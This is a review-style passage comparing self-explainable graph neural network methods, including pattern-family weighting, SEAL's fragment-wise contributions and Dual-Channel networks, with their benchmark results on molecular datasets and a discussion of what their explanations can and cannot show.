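Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis*, begin with a vocabulary of seven families: paths, trees, graphlets, cycles, cliques (sets of nodes that are all joined to each other), wheels and stars. For each family, the method samples ten subgraphs from a graph, and a message-passing network turns them into an average vector z. The vector for the whole graph is

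g = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂ + … + λ₇z₇

where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. On MUTAG, cycles received a weight of 0.65 and paths 0.10. On a protein dataset, paths received 0.55.

It is tempting to interpret these weights as shares of importance, but the model does not determine them. With two families,

0.8z₁ + 0.2z₂ = 0.2(4z₁) + 0.8(z₂/4)

The networks that compute z₁ and z₂ can learn either scale, so the same predictions are compatible with a weight of 0.8 or 0.2 for the first family. The weights varied little over ten training runs, but possibly only because all runs began with vectors of similar size. The paper also describes a version that combines fixed graph kernels, which training cannot rescale, but the weights still depend on each kernel's units.

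The families also overlap, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A path of three atoms is also a tree, a star and a graphlet. On NCI1, cliques received the largest weight, 0.57. Molecules rarely contain triangles, so most of these cliques are probably single bonds, which a chemist would be unlikely to guess from the name. Each weight applies to a whole dataset, so it cannot explain the prediction for a single molecule. A nonlinear classifier follows the weighting, so the final score is not a sum of separate contributions from each family.

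### SEAL: a sum over chemical fragments

SEAL, which Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, introduce, comes closer to the linear classifier. It cuts a molecule into fragments by chemical rules, so that every atom belongs to exactly one fragment. A message-passing network computes the atoms' vectors, and a small neural network turns the sum of the vectors in fragment k into a contribution cₖ. The prediction is

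ŷ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + b

The score is therefore an exact sum with one term for each occurrence of a substructure. For TNT, a chemist can see how much each of the three nitro groups contributes.

An exact sum is not enough if messages carry information from one fragment to another, because a nitro group's term could then include the effect of a sulfonamide next to it. SEAL uses separate weights for messages within and between fragments:

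h′ᵢ = Whᵢ + W_in max hⱼ + W_out max hⱼ

The first maximum is over atom i's neighbours in the same fragment, and the second is over its neighbours in other fragments. Training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values in W_out. Musiał and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not make predictions significantly worse.

The aromatic nitro group illustrates a drawback of this penalty. SEAL's rules always separate a side group from its ring, so if no messages pass between fragments, a nitro group contributes the same amount on a ring as on a chain, unless the atoms' input features differ. If messages do pass, the model can learn the difference, but the nitro group's term then partly describes the ring. For detecting PAINS, structures that often cause false alarms in drug screening, the selected λ was 0, so the penalty placed no limit on messages.

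Musiał and colleagues tested SEAL on the molecules that Proszewska and colleagues had labelled using known rules. The table shows how well each method ranked the expected atoms, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The other methods explained GIN's predictions.

| Task | SEAL | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| More than four rings | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Indole (a double ring with nitrogen) | 0.96 | 0.87 |
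| PAINS | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Boron | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Largest ring | 0.34 | 0.67 |

SEAL did worse on boron because its fragmentation rules often leave the boron atom inside a larger fragment, and all atoms in the fragment share the credit for the prediction. On the largest-ring task, it predicted the labels almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) but ranked the expected atoms worse than chance. Either the fragments are too coarse, or the network relies on something other than the ring.

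SEAL also had much better Fidelity scores on a dataset about blocking a heart ion channel. When the test kept only the top 10% of atoms, the predicted class changed for 9% of molecules with SEAL, compared with 49% for the other methods. Musiał and colleagues point out that a test of SEAL can remove contributions directly instead of masking atoms. If SEAL was tested this way here, it avoided the unfamiliar graphs that masking created for the other methods, and part of its advantage comes from that difference in testing.

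In a user study, chemists with at least a master's degree saw nine explanations for each of 19 molecules and chose the one that best marked the atoms that increase water solubility. SEAL's explanation was the most popular for 14 molecules. All explanations marked about half the atoms, and one of the two random controls marked whole fragments, so the study could check whether the chemists just preferred tidy shapes. The result is good evidence that SEAL's explanations are plausible, but the chemists judged them against their knowledge of chemistry, not against the model.

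### Adding a channel for simple rules

Some classes don't depend on any connected pattern, such as when a graph's class is determined by whether it has more blue nodes than red ones. Azzolin and colleagues designed Dual-Channel networks for such cases. One channel is a self-explainable network that selects a subgraph, and the other is a simple, readable predictor that uses node features and ignores edges. The model can learn to use either channel or both.

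For the coloured graphs, the second channel could express the rule by comparing two counts, so the first channel would not need to select anything. If a class depended on both a ring and the number of nitrogen atoms, the first channel could focus on the ring, which would keep its subgraph small. On three artificial and five real datasets, Dual-Channel networks performed as well as or better than common self-explainable networks and could recover short rules.

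Either channel could detect some features, such as boron, so training determines which channel their effect is attributed to. The subgraph channel is still an extractor followed by a classifier, so adding a second channel does not by itself rule out degenerate explanations.

### The effect on accuracy

Most of these papers report results on MUTAG and NCI1. The table compares each model's accuracy (%) with the GIN accuracy reported in the same paper.

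| Model | MUTAG | GIN | NCI1 | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs (best version) | 89.2 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 80.0 |
| Structural masks | 85.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Local Relational Pooling | 90.0 | 89.4 | – | – |
| Ego-CNN | 93.1 | – | 80.7 | – |
| Pattern families | 94.9 | 84.5 | 85.8 | 73.4 |

GIN's own accuracy on MUTAG ranges from 78.1% to 89.4%, so differences between papers are weak evidence about the models. NCI1 is more informative because it is over 20 times larger. Hidden graphs and structural masks score six or seven points below GIN there. Cosmo and colleagues explain that masks become harder to train with many node labels. The pattern families gain 12 points, but their scores can no longer be split exactly.

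Where SEAL did worse than GIN, the differences were smaller. Its AUC was 0.85 against GIN's 0.86 for the heart ion channel, and 0.81 against 0.86 for inhibition of an enzyme that breaks down drugs. Its average error in predicting solubility was 0.47, compared with 0.41 for GIN.

### When the vocabulary lacks the true cause

All these designs can attribute a prediction only to substructures in their vocabulary, which is the best objection to them. If the true cause is missing, the model assigns its effect to substructures that occur with it. SEAL's boron results are a mild example, since the fragment was correct but too large. Patterns that always occur together also share credit, even in SEAL, whose fragments do not overlap.

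Users can at least inspect the vocabulary. A chemist who looks through SEAL's fragments can see that boron is rarely its own fragment, add a rule that separates it, and retrain the model. Plain rules also make mistakes easier to find. Lanciano and colleagues print a rule for their smaller pair of brain subgraphs that links more edges in the typically developing group's set to autism. This contradicts the definition of that set, so a careful reader can tell that the classes are swapped.

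I find this reply convincing for SEAL and contrast subgraphs, but not for hidden graphs, because inspecting a hidden graph is of little use when a different one would give the same predictions.

Even when the vocabulary is readable, people will notice a missing pattern only if they think to look for it. Comparing the model with an unrestricted network can help. For example, GIN's higher AUC on the drug-metabolising enzyme suggests that SEAL's fragments, or its limits on messages, leave out something useful. Equal accuracy would not prove that the vocabulary is complete, because a model without a feature for nitro groups could predict just as well from chlorine atoms that usually occur alongside them.
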